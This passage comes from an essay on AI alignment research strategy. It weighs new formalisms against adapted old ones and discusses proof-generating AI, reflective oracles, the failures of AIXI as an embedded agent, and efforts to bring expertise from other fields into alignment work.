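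AI systems that write proofs weaken some of the arguments for adapting old formalisms. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a person who relies on generated proofs needs to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, but doesn't need to follow every line. If software can check the proofs, having few expert readers is less of a problem for a new formalism. The existing theorems of an old formalism also become a smaller advantage, because new ones are easier to prove. An inventor can try out a definition, see what follows from it and revise it.

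Readers still have to learn the definitions, mostly when the formalism is new. A proof checker would probably have caught the gap in the delays paper, but it would not have shown whether the existing framework was good enough. The essay also concedes that nobody can check whether the universe is the kind of structure such theorems describe.

### Mixed strategies

Some researchers combine the two approaches by applying a new formalism to an old open question. The clearest example is the use of reflective oracles to address the grain of truth problem. MIRI also had its own reason to study this problem, because an agent that meets an equally capable agent needs a way to predict it. Such overlaps between old questions and AI safety are uncommon, and a researcher who waits for one may neglect safety problems that researchers in other fields have not posed.

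The opposite combination is to extend an old model until it fails. Wyeth and Hutter tried to state exactly the failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI as an embedded agent and to prove that they occur, and their work produced specific theorems about them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that they meant joint AIXI as an illustration of those failures, not as a good design.

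The Google researchers also point out that when joint AIXI interacts with an environment from its own class of hypotheses, the combined behaviour is not guaranteed to belong to that class. Failures like this show what a new object has to provide, in this case that guarantee, and the researchers' oracles provide it.

A third approach is to divide the work between people. Aaronson, in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, announced a research group at the University of Texas at Austin that would also act as a "consulting shop", to which anyone in alignment could bring problems in theoretical computer science. Britain's Alignment Project similarly tries to bring in experts from relevant fields. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, which grew out of an October 2025 talk by UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, explains that it is hard to know which fields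 are relevant because nobody yet knows whether alignment is a security problem, with an adversary to defend against, or a matter of steering training towards regions where systems behave well. Cryptographers might help most if it is a security problem, and specialists in training dynamics if it is a matter of steering. Both groups need someone to turn a worry about AI into a question they can work on, the step Yudkowsky valued most.
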